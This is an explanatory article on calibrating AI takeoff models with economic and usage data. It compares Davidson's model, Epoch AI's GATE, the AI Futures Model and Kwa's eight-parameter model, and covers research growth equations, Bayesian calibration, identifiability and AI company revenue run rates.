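# Calibrating AI takeoff models with economic and usage data

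## What calibration on indirect data involves

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from partly automating AI research or the economy to far exceeding human ability, and the term also refers to the speed of that change. A takeoff model is a computer simulation of this period. The modeller supplies assumptions about chips, researchers and the difficulty of research, and the simulation produces a path of AI capability over time. *Calibration* means choosing those assumptions so that the simulated path agrees with observations. Many of the available observations are indirect. Company revenue, spending on computing, prices, usage logs and staff productivity all depend on AI capability, but also on other factors.

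A takeoff model usually estimates how much time separates one stage of automation from another. The researcher Tom Davidson's model, set out in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, covers the period between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could automate all of them. With the default parameters, the median length of this period was 3.6 years. A model also lets other people see and dispute a forecaster's assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives this as a reason for its own model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and adds that only some of the parameter values rest on data, while the rest are intuitive guesses. Between April and December 2025, the group's median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence.

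### Quantities that no instrument shows

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's best system with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled. Physical compute multiplied by efficiency gives *effective compute*, the amount that the old methods would have needed. Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that they usually estimate it as a remainder. They take the rise in capability, subtract the part that growth in training compute would have produced on its own, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Any mistake in the compute figures or in the measure of capability therefore ends up in the efficiency estimate.

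The mistakes can be large. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates of compute efficiency gains that range from about 1.1 times a year to 300 times a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top of most benchmarks too soon for anyone to follow a long trend. A small sample can also mislead badly. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after its rival Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

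The share of research tasks that AI has automated is no easier to observe. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents a deliberately small model that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, but not how fast capability grows after that. Its author, Thomas Kwa, puts the share at between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026 and calls the parameter assumptions "basically educated guesses". If AI does its tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, automating a share f speeds research up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so Kwa's range corresponds to a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2 times. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be a better source, but METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run one accurately. The available estimates are self-reports that come with heavy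 warnings. METR's own survey found a speed-up of around 2 times, and the document that accompanied Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reported around 4 times. Under Kwa's formula these would mean automated shares of 50% and 75%, which are very different stages of a takeoff.

Modellers must also estimate how difficult further progress will be. They cannot observe this directly, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, so they can only infer it from how much effort past gains took. This requires the efficiency estimates already described and a record of research effort, which laboratories mostly do not publish. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

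### A ball, a flight and a tape measure

Other sciences have the same problem with their simulators. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces the methods for dealing with it through an example. Someone throws a ball with a known force but at an unknown angle on a breezy day, and an assistant measures how far away it lands.

The angle is a *parameter*, a fixed input to the simulation. The ball's position and speed at each moment of the flight make up the *hidden state*, which changes constantly and which nobody records. The *forward model* consists of the laws of motion, which determine the flight from the angle and a gust of wind. The *observation model* is the equation that connects the flight to the number in the assistant's notebook, which is the landing distance plus any tape-measure error.

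In a takeoff model, the hidden state includes algorithmic efficiency and the automated share of research, both of which change from month to month. The parameters are constants, such as the one that governs how quickly research gets harder. The forward model computes next month's state from this month's. An observation model then predicts the revenue or benchmark score a company would report if the simulated state were correct.

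A benchmark score needs only a simple observation model, in which the score is approximately capability plus a modest error. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combine many benchmarks into a single capability scale, and Epoch AI publishes scores on such a scale with error ranges. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores 155.07, with a range of 153.04 to 157.24. The approximation can fail because developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally useful elsewhere, but the score does not depend on price.

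Revenue equals price times quantity sold, and the quantity depends on how capable the system is, how many customers have adopted it and whether the company has enough chips to serve them. If a company's revenue quadruples in a year, its models may have become good enough for new kinds of work, last year's model may have spread to four times as many offices, or a new data centre may have let the company serve customers who had been waiting. An observation model for revenue therefore has to represent price, adoption and supply, each with its own parameters. It must also allow for value that the seller never collects, since Cunningham and colleagues expect AI companies' revenue to be only a small share of the value that AI creates. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to revenue growth, which it put at around 4.1 times a year in late 2025, but objects that nobody knows what level of revenue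 would correspond to human-level AI.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Before the assistant measures anything, some throwing angles are already more plausible than others. People rarely throw straight up. The *prior* is the probability distribution that expresses this knowledge. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed distance if the angle had a given value, and it comes from running the forward model and the observation model together. The *posterior* is the distribution over angles once the measurement is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

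p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the parameters and x for the data. The posterior, on the left, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. An angle has a high posterior probability if it was plausible beforehand and would have made the measured distance likely.

Deistler and colleagues work this out for a distance of 13 metres and find a posterior with two humps. Either a low throw or a high one could have landed there, while a throw at a middling angle would have gone too far. Averaging the two humps would give an angle that is very unlikely given the measurement, which is a good reason to keep the whole distribution instead of a single best value.

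More measurements do not always help. A parameter is *identifiable* if enough data could determine its value. Without air resistance, balls thrown at 30 and 60 degrees at the same speed land at the same distance, so even a thousand perfect measurements of distance could not show which angle was used. Measuring flight time would, because the higher throw stays in the air longer. When the data cannot distinguish two values, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability exactly as it was in the prior, so a modeller who looks only at the posterior may mistake an earlier assumption for a finding.

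### The research growth equation

Most of the forward models in this field contain some version of one equation:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, the combined contribution of human researchers, AI systems and the computers that run their experiments. The left-hand side is how fast efficiency rises. Many versions have a constant in front, which a suitable choice of units makes equal to one. The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to software.

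The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. Doubling every input to the production of goods at least doubles output, because the same work can be done twice, but two research teams that find the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm between them. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling effort raises the speed by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times the effort.

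The exponent β (beta) describes how research gets harder as discoveries accumulate. A larger β means that the easy gains run out sooner. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data, a gain developers can make only once.

Both λ and 1 − β are elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. At β = 0.3, a 1% higher S makes progress 0.7% faster. Because progress speeds up by less than S grows, the growth rate of S in per cent per year falls.

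If research effort stays constant at R = 1 and S starts at 1, the equation's solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), where t is in years. The growth rate of S starts at 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| β | S after 1 year | S after 5 years | S after 10 years | Growth rate at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 21 | 102 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 | 17% |
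| 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 9% |

Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. That is 23% longer at β = 0.3, while at β = 1 the doublings take one year, then two, then four. Kwa's range for β in METR's simpler model is 0.3 to 1, so the lower three rows are all plausible. Their values of S differ by a factor of nine after ten years, but only by a fifth after one year, which is far less than the uncertainty in any published estimate of S.

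During a takeoff R would rise, because AI would be doing part of the research. In the extreme case, AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If gains in training efficiency carry over to running the models, doubling S then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can support. R rises in proportion to S, so the right-hand side becomes S^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, but slows if λ is smaller, even though research is fully automated. This is why so much of the literature concentrates on the ratio λ/β, the *returns to research effort*.

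A period of steady growth also reveals only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. If S and R both triple every year, the equation requires λ and β to be equal, but 0.4 and 0.4 fit exactly as well as 0.8 and 0.8. The two pairs would give different results only if growth stopped being steady. For example, a sudden tenfold rise in R would make progress 2.5 times faster with λ at 0.4 and 6.3 times faster with λ at 0.8. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the wider economy, takes a ratio of 1.25 from earlier data-based estimates for software. It then assumes, without data, that λ is 0.4 and divides to get 0.32 for the parameter that corresponds to β.

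R also depends on how its inputs combine. Inputs are *complementary* when an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. A common formula for labour L and compute C, with equal weights, is R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a negative ρ (rho) makes the two complementary. If ρ is −0.2, C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and R approaches 2^5, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar ceiling for the same ρ, with an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeding up software progress by at most about 30 times.

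It is still unclear whether the real ρ is negative. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of such a formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

### The order of the work

Modellers must first choose a forward model, because λ, β and ρ have values only within one. They then link each record to the hidden state with an observation model. Before fitting, they check which parameters the records could determine, because fitting software will return a value for β even when the data determine only a ratio of parameters. Fitting combines the prior and the records into a posterior. A different forward model may match the same records with different parameters, so modellers then compare the alternatives. The points where the models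 differ suggest what to measure next.

Last, the modellers test the fitted model against data they did not use to fit it. This is unusually hard when the process being modelled has barely begun. Kwa would like to run METR's simpler model on data from before 2026 but thinks this probably cannot be done, because the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was hardly any before 2025.

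## Choosing a takeoff model

Modellers can start from one of four published takeoff models: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025), the AI Futures Model (December 2025) and the small model Thomas Kwa described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. All four contain some version of the research growth equation, but they differ in which quantities they calculate and which the modeller must supply.

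Modellers can use data on AI spending to test GATE, but only as an input to Kwa's model. Kwa's model takes the growth of compute as given, so if spending on AI data centres doubled in a year, the modeller would update the compute series and leave the equations unchanged. GATE calculates spending from assumptions about technology and about how much people value future consumption. If GATE had predicted a fivefold rise, the doubling would be evidence against those assumptions.

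### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson presented this model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cross at a certain speed.

The distance is the *effective FLOP gap*, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, the usual unit of computation. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy than AI that can do only 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), but Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

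The speed is the growth of the largest training run:

effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency. If the product grows by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

AI affects the pace of its own development, so the model repeats the calculation in small time steps. It tracks software, FLOP per dollar, physical capital and the size of the largest run. At each step it multiplies the three factors and looks up the share of tasks that a run of that size can automate. In the best-guess scenario, a run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms can automate 20% of tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36 FLOP can automate all of them. Three production functions then use labour, capital and AI to calculate the output of goods and services, hardware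 research and software research. The next step starts with better chips and algorithms from that research and larger runs funded by economic growth. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, labour and general productivity follow paths set outside the model.

Each production function is a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, like the earlier formula that combines labour and compute through ρ. This form limits how much partial automation can raise output. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks and at least matches the people it replaces, output rises by at least the factor in Kwa's formula, 1/(1 − x). If AI labour becomes so plentiful that only the human tasks hold output back, the factor is 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies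 it by between 4 and 64.

This simplified calculation leaves out capital. In the full model, some tasks need machines that neither people nor AI can replace. Without additional capital, even unlimited AI labour would therefore raise world output only about sixfold, a figure Davidson calls a "wild guess".

The evidence behind the other default values varies widely. For hardware, Davidson fitted the research equation to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The equivalent figure for software, 1.25 doublings, rests on a shaky estimate of spending and an assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which is slower than most measurements show.

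Davidson estimates the size of the effective FLOP gap mainly from analogies. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. In people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives 120 extra points, which Davidson thinks is enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so this analogy puts the gap at about two orders of magnitude.

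In Davidson's model, investment grows at recent rates until AI can automate 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up" to its potential. From then on, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Davidson chose such rates partly by looking at other industries that met a sudden rise in demand, including wartime munitions and American defence and space research after the Second World War. Davidson calls the investment assumptions "hacky" because the model doesn't represent firms' reasons for investing.

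The report contains one early use of indirect data, which shows that even very rough data can change a parameter estimate substantially when the prior is wide. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested to Davidson that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The analysis ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters, and redrew those that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research. This rule lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, and shortened the median takeoff from about five years to four. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff further, to about three years.

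The model's outputs include world GDP, chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and the size of the largest run. Davidson warns that the GDP growth rates are probably too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and putting it to use. To compare them with real GDP, a modeller would have to add that delay to the observation model.

### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. It assumes a *social planner*, a single imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training new models and running existing ones. A solver searches for the plan that gives the highest total well-being from consumption, with later years given less weight. The results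 therefore include heavy spending on AI only if the assumed benefits justify it.

The state consists of seven quantities: the labour force, physical capital, the stock of computing hardware, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, the size of the largest training run and total effective compute. One equation governs each kind of efficiency. For software it is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

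where I is research spending in dollars. Multiplying both sides by S gives the research growth equation again, with φ (phi) in the place of β and dollars in the place of research effort. Epoch AI chose the scale factor θ so that software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year. A further term slows this growth to zero as S approaches a ceiling.

The stock of computing hardware, Q, changes according to

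dQ/dt = I_q × H − 0.3 × Q

Here H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and I_q is spending on new chips after *adjustment costs*, the extra expense of expanding a supply chain quickly. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. Effective compute is Q × S, so a better algorithm improves every chip at once, while a better chip design improves only new chips.

The next equation gives f, the share of labour tasks that AI can do, as a function of the effective compute behind the best system. The share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at a level called T. By default, T is 10^36.5 FLOP. The largest training run at the start uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10.8 orders of magnitude less, and the default threshold lies 55% of that distance below T, near 10^30.6 FLOP. Each tenfold increase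 beyond the threshold then automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Extra compute at run time can partly replace training compute. In Epoch AI's example, letting a system use 100 times as much compute on a task has the same effect as making its training run ten times larger.

Finally, with the default exponents, world output is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is physical capital. W combines all labour tasks through a CES function with ρ = −0.65. On tasks that AI can do, *digital workers* add to the human workers. Their number is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. A is general productivity and is constant, so AI raises output by adding labour and not by speeding up science in general.

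The paper's tables list 37 inputs for the core model, including starting values such as world output, and five more for optional add-ons. Some are based on direct data. Epoch AI took the rate at which chips wear out from the 18,688 graphics processors of the Titan supercomputer, and the two-year timescale for expanding chip supply from 635 factory construction projects. The value of T comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated training requirements by analogy with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI calls the ceiling on software efficiency "highly speculative".

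Epoch AI calibrated the starting share of 10% using indirect data. It fixed the other parameters and solved for the share at which the model's compute spending, relative to world output, matches the real figure. A separate estimate of how much the tasks in production changed between 1987 and 2017 also came to about 10%.

Epoch AI's default of 0.14 for the exponent λ, used for both software and chips, combines an estimate from outside AI research with an assumption about spending. The estimate is the 0.4 mentioned earlier, which comes from human researchers working on the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI multiplied it by 0.35 because it assumed that a 1% rise in spending adds only 0.35% to research labour. With φ at 0.32, software efficiency in the long run grows at 0.14/0.32, or 0.44 times, the growth rate of spending. Spending growth of 25% a year would eventually support software growth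 of 11% a year, before the ceiling slows it. Using Davidson's figure of 1.25 in place of 0.44 gives 31%.

The tables and the text also disagree on some defaults. One table gives 0.0625 for the software λ, but the text derives 0.14. The ceiling on software efficiency is 10^4 in the table and 10^5 in the text. A model built from the tables will therefore differ from one built from the text.

In the paper's conclusion, Epoch AI acknowledges "very limited empirical evidence to anchor the calibration of many key parameters", including the returns to research, the automation curve and the complementarity between tasks. In its guide to the online version, Epoch AI recommends the model for qualitative patterns and describes its quantitative predictions as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". It also warns that the solver can fail to find the best plan, and suggests changing the parameters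 slightly to check whether a surprising result persists. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as further work.

GATE makes predictions that records could contradict. It predicts world output, consumption, investment in chips and research, both kinds of efficiency, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that are automated. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when the model came out.

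### Reviews of GATE

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and outside reviewer, argues in comments published by Epoch AI that GATE handles the hardest questions about takeoff with "fatal assumptions", which in effect ignore superhuman performance. The equations support his criticism, because once the largest training run passes T, AI can do every task and further training has no effect. After that point, digital workers can become more numerous but not more capable.

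GATE also gives AI no direct part in research, because its research equations measure research input only in dollars. The AI Futures Project nevertheless groups it with Davidson's model as one that divides AI research into tasks and automates them. In GATE, a laboratory whose AI systems did the work of a thousand extra staff would progress no faster than one with the same budget and no such systems. Epoch AI defends total spending as a simpler measure that becomes more relevant as AI replaces human researchers, and suggests lowering λ if users expect people to remain a bottleneck.

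Greenblatt adds that GATE does not track the compute that companies use for experiments, which Greenblatt thinks exceeds what they use for training or for running models for useful work. GATE's preset for the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation, and changing the parameters did not seem to make it aggressive enough, though trouble with the website left this uncertain. Calibration can only adjust the probabilities of paths that a model can produce, so if no parameter values in GATE generate a takeoff as fast as Greenblatt expects, the probability of that takeoff stays at zero regardless of the data.

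The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, is far more favourable and recommends publication. Golub praises the separate treatment of hardware and software and the attention to physical limits. Golub's main reservation is that ρ stays constant throughout the simulation. AI that does routine work today may make experienced professionals more valuable, but later systems may supervise or replace them, so a value of ρ that fits early data could be wrong by the time of the takeoff. Golub also doubts that labour is the right name for what the economy accumulates, since the lasting assets are algorithms and hardware. The review also asks for a clearer account of how running costs depend on a model's size.

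Epoch AI partly answers both of Golub's conceptual points in the published paper. It lists the constant ρ among the model's limitations and defends the accumulation of labour as a metaphor that keeps the equations simple.

Golub also asked for a study of how real investment might differ from the planner's choices. Firms do not receive all the benefits of their research or bear all its risks, so they could invest too little or too much. Epoch AI has an optional setting called the *R&D wedge*, which makes the planner see only a fraction of the return on research. A second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, and a third stops workers from changing tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with all three add-ons switched on. In the default scenario, world GDP grows by 23% in 2027, which astonished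 the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

The wedge makes GATE harder to test against investment data. If companies spend less than GATE predicts, AI may be harder to build than the defaults imply, or companies may collect less of the return than a planner would. The default wedge is 8, the permitted range is 2 to 20, and Epoch AI counts it among the highly uncertain inputs. A modeller could therefore explain a large shortfall in spending by adjusting the wedge alone, without learning whether AI is harder to build than the defaults imply.

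### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers only the development of AI software. It does not include the automation of chip design, chip production or the wider economy, and the modeller has to supply the growth of compute and human research staff as inputs. But it describes the inner workings of an AI company in much more detail.

The AI Futures Project's model also drops the analogy with the brain. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR measures time horizons on a set of software tasks. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's measurements and guesses which time horizon corresponds to the *Automated Coder*, the milestone at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The extrapolation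 determines how much effective compute the milestone requires.

The calculation then runs in a loop. Effective compute determines the share of coding that AI can do. A CES function with ρ = −2 combines automated and human coding tasks, and a second one, with ρ = −0.15, combines the resulting labour with compute for experiments. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments, determines how much progress each experiment yields. This progress raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

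The same formulas apply throughout, but different parts of the loop dominate at different times. Before the Automated Coder, progress depends mostly on inputs and on the automation of coding. After it, experiment compute becomes the bottleneck and improvements in taste matter more. These improvements lead to a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. From there, the outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no additional compute. The simulations range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until more compute arrives.

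Kwa counts 33 parameters in this model. The time-horizon record supports some of them, but others are guesses about things no benchmark measures, such as how quickly taste improves. The forecast is sensitive even to the supported parameters. According to METR, changing just one of them, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

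The group does not treat the model's output as its final forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved the median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He was correcting by hand for *model discrepancy*, the gap between the real process and a forward model at its best parameter values.

The equations don't include revenue, which the AI Futures Project extrapolates separately as one of several competing forecasting methods. At the growth rate mentioned earlier, revenue would grow from about $20 billion to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by around the end of 2031.

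### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted a version of the AI Futures Model that people could understand and that did not depend on time horizons. The result took about 15 hours to build and consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Only software efficiency, S, has an equation of motion. The automated share of research, f, follows directly from S and compute, C. Kwa supplies compute and human research labour, L, as time series. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

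The first equation is the research growth equation with research effort written out. People work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so each of those tasks receives 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) give the returns to labour and to compute. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of one input never caps the research effort that more of the other can produce. This form, called *Cobb–Douglas*, is the limit of a CES function as ρ approaches zero.

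In the second equation, σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of AI research. The parameter v determines how quickly automation responds to capability. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

In Kwa's model, efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold in January 2026, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, going from 50% to 99% automation would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, depending on where v falls in its range. The rate changes in the full simulation because automation speeds up research, research gets harder and compute growth slows. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, v and β still affect the date of 99% automation much more than the other parameters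 do.

Automation speeds up research less than the automated share f suggests. It multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 1/(1 − f), but research speed rises only by that multiplier raised to the power α, which is about 0.2 near the middle of Kwa's ranges. Going from 50% to 99% automation gives each remaining task 50 times as much human labour, but makes research only 50^0.2, or about 2.2, times as fast. A survey that asks staff about their own productivity therefore measures something different from the pace of progress.

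Kwa made educated guesses for the parameters, based on other models and on asking around. Kwa also chose three cautious assumptions: efficiency starts from a fixed growth rate instead of an accelerating time horizon, AI automates at most almost all of the research, and plentiful AI labour on one task cannot compensate at all for scarce human labour on another.

Davidson's formula for the limits of automation lets us compare this last choice across models. If AI did half of the tasks in unlimited quantity, total work would increase 2-fold in Kwa's model, up to 2.8-fold for coding in the AI Futures Model, and up to 8-fold in Davidson's simplified calculation. At 90% automation, the figures are 10, 32 and 1,000, respectively. Even researchers who measured the automated share perfectly would still need to know ρ to calculate the speedup.

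Kwa combines labour and compute with a Cobb–Douglas function, a less cautious choice than the AI Futures Project's. Lifland objected that under this function infinite compute would produce infinite progress. Kwa finds this less absurd than it sounds, since developers with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Kwa also points out that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 during the simulated period, so the choice has little effect on the results.

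### Which records feed a model and which can test it

Takeoff models differ most clearly in how they treat spending. In Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model, the modeller uses spending data to construct the compute series that the model takes as input. If investors lost interest in 2027, both forecasts would be wrong, but the error would be in the compute series, and the equations for research could still be right. Davidson's model is a partial exception because its AI spending follows a preset path but also rises with the GDP that the model calculates.

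Taking spending as given, as Kwa's model does, avoids one source of calibration error. GATE models both why companies invest and what the investment achieves, so an error in the first part can distort the parameters of the second. Data on inputs can also help with calibration when combined with other records. Compute growth alone is not enough to estimate β, but combining it with the efficiency gains that followed can help narrow the range.

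The same kind of data may calibrate a model at one date and test it at a later one. Kwa uses the automated share in January 2026 as a starting point, so only later measurements can test the predicted rise. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons up to 2025 in the same way. GATE is matched to the initial level of compute spending, so that level can't test the model, but later spending can. All four models also take the recent growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as given and predict how it changes.

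Some of the most plentiful records, such as AI companies' revenue, don't match anything the models calculate. Revenue enters only through Davidson's rough limit on early automation. Usage logs come closest to GATE's digital workers, but GATE distinguishes tasks only by how hard they are to automate, so a modeller would first have to rank real tasks by that difficulty. GATE also leaves out wages and interest rates because it models an economy controlled by a single planner, without markets. Epoch AI would like to add them, since market prices reflect expectations and could be used to test the model earlier.

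| Record | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | Input, partly prediction | Prediction | Input | Input |
| Research spending or staff | Input | Prediction | Input | Input |
| World GDP | Prediction | Prediction | Absent | Absent |
| Chip performance per dollar | Prediction | Prediction | Input, within compute | Input, within compute |
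| Algorithmic efficiency | Prediction | Prediction | Prediction | Prediction |
| Time horizon | Absent | Absent | Input to 2025, then prediction | Absent |
| Productivity gain of research staff | Prediction | Absent | Prediction | Input for January 2026, then prediction |
| AI company revenue | Input, as a limit on early automation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Usage logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
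| Prices of AI services, wages, interest rates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

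## Linking AI company revenue to capability

None of the four takeoff models calculates AI companies' revenue. To calibrate one against revenue data, a modeller has to add an equation that predicts revenue from simulated capability, using the same definition of revenue as the published figures.

### The revenue record

Epoch AI keeps a database that combines AI companies' disclosures with reports from outlets such as The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters. It converts them into annualised figures, mostly *run rates*, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together, so that a customer who switches from one to the other does not look like growth.

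| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | about 2.5-fold |

The last row combines two later reports. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Anthropic's run rate as about $81 billion on 31 October, a figure from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* gives OpenAI's as $50 billion at the end of November and roughly the same two months earlier.

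A trend can fit past revenue very well and still mislead about future revenue. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's run rate from its first $1 billion onwards. The curves fitted almost perfectly, with growth of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The data weakly favoured, by 7 to 1, a curve in which Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold a year in July 2025. Anthropic's run rate then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later, or about 14-fold a year. The curves without the slowdown projected that the two companies would draw level in August 2026, and the curve with it projected December. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had already passed OpenAI's in the second quarter.

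### Run rates and booked revenue

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by adding 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times monthly subscription fees. Usage fees brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, so an unusual four weeks can change the run rate substantially. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant's account of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If that spending fell within one 28-day window, it added $6.5 billion to the run rate.

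Growth rates measured over a few weeks are very noisy. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to about $71 billion over August and September, or 1.7-fold annualized growth. In October it rose to $81 billion, or 4.9-fold annualized growth. Press reports with vague dates add another error, since at tenfold annual growth, a one-month dating mistake shifts the estimated run rate by about a fifth.

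*Booked revenue* is what a company records under accounting rules for a period that has ended. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion for 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but ended the year with a run rate of $9 billion. Booked revenue was lower because sales grew during the year. A company whose revenue grows fourfold a year at a steady pace books 54% of its year-end run rate.

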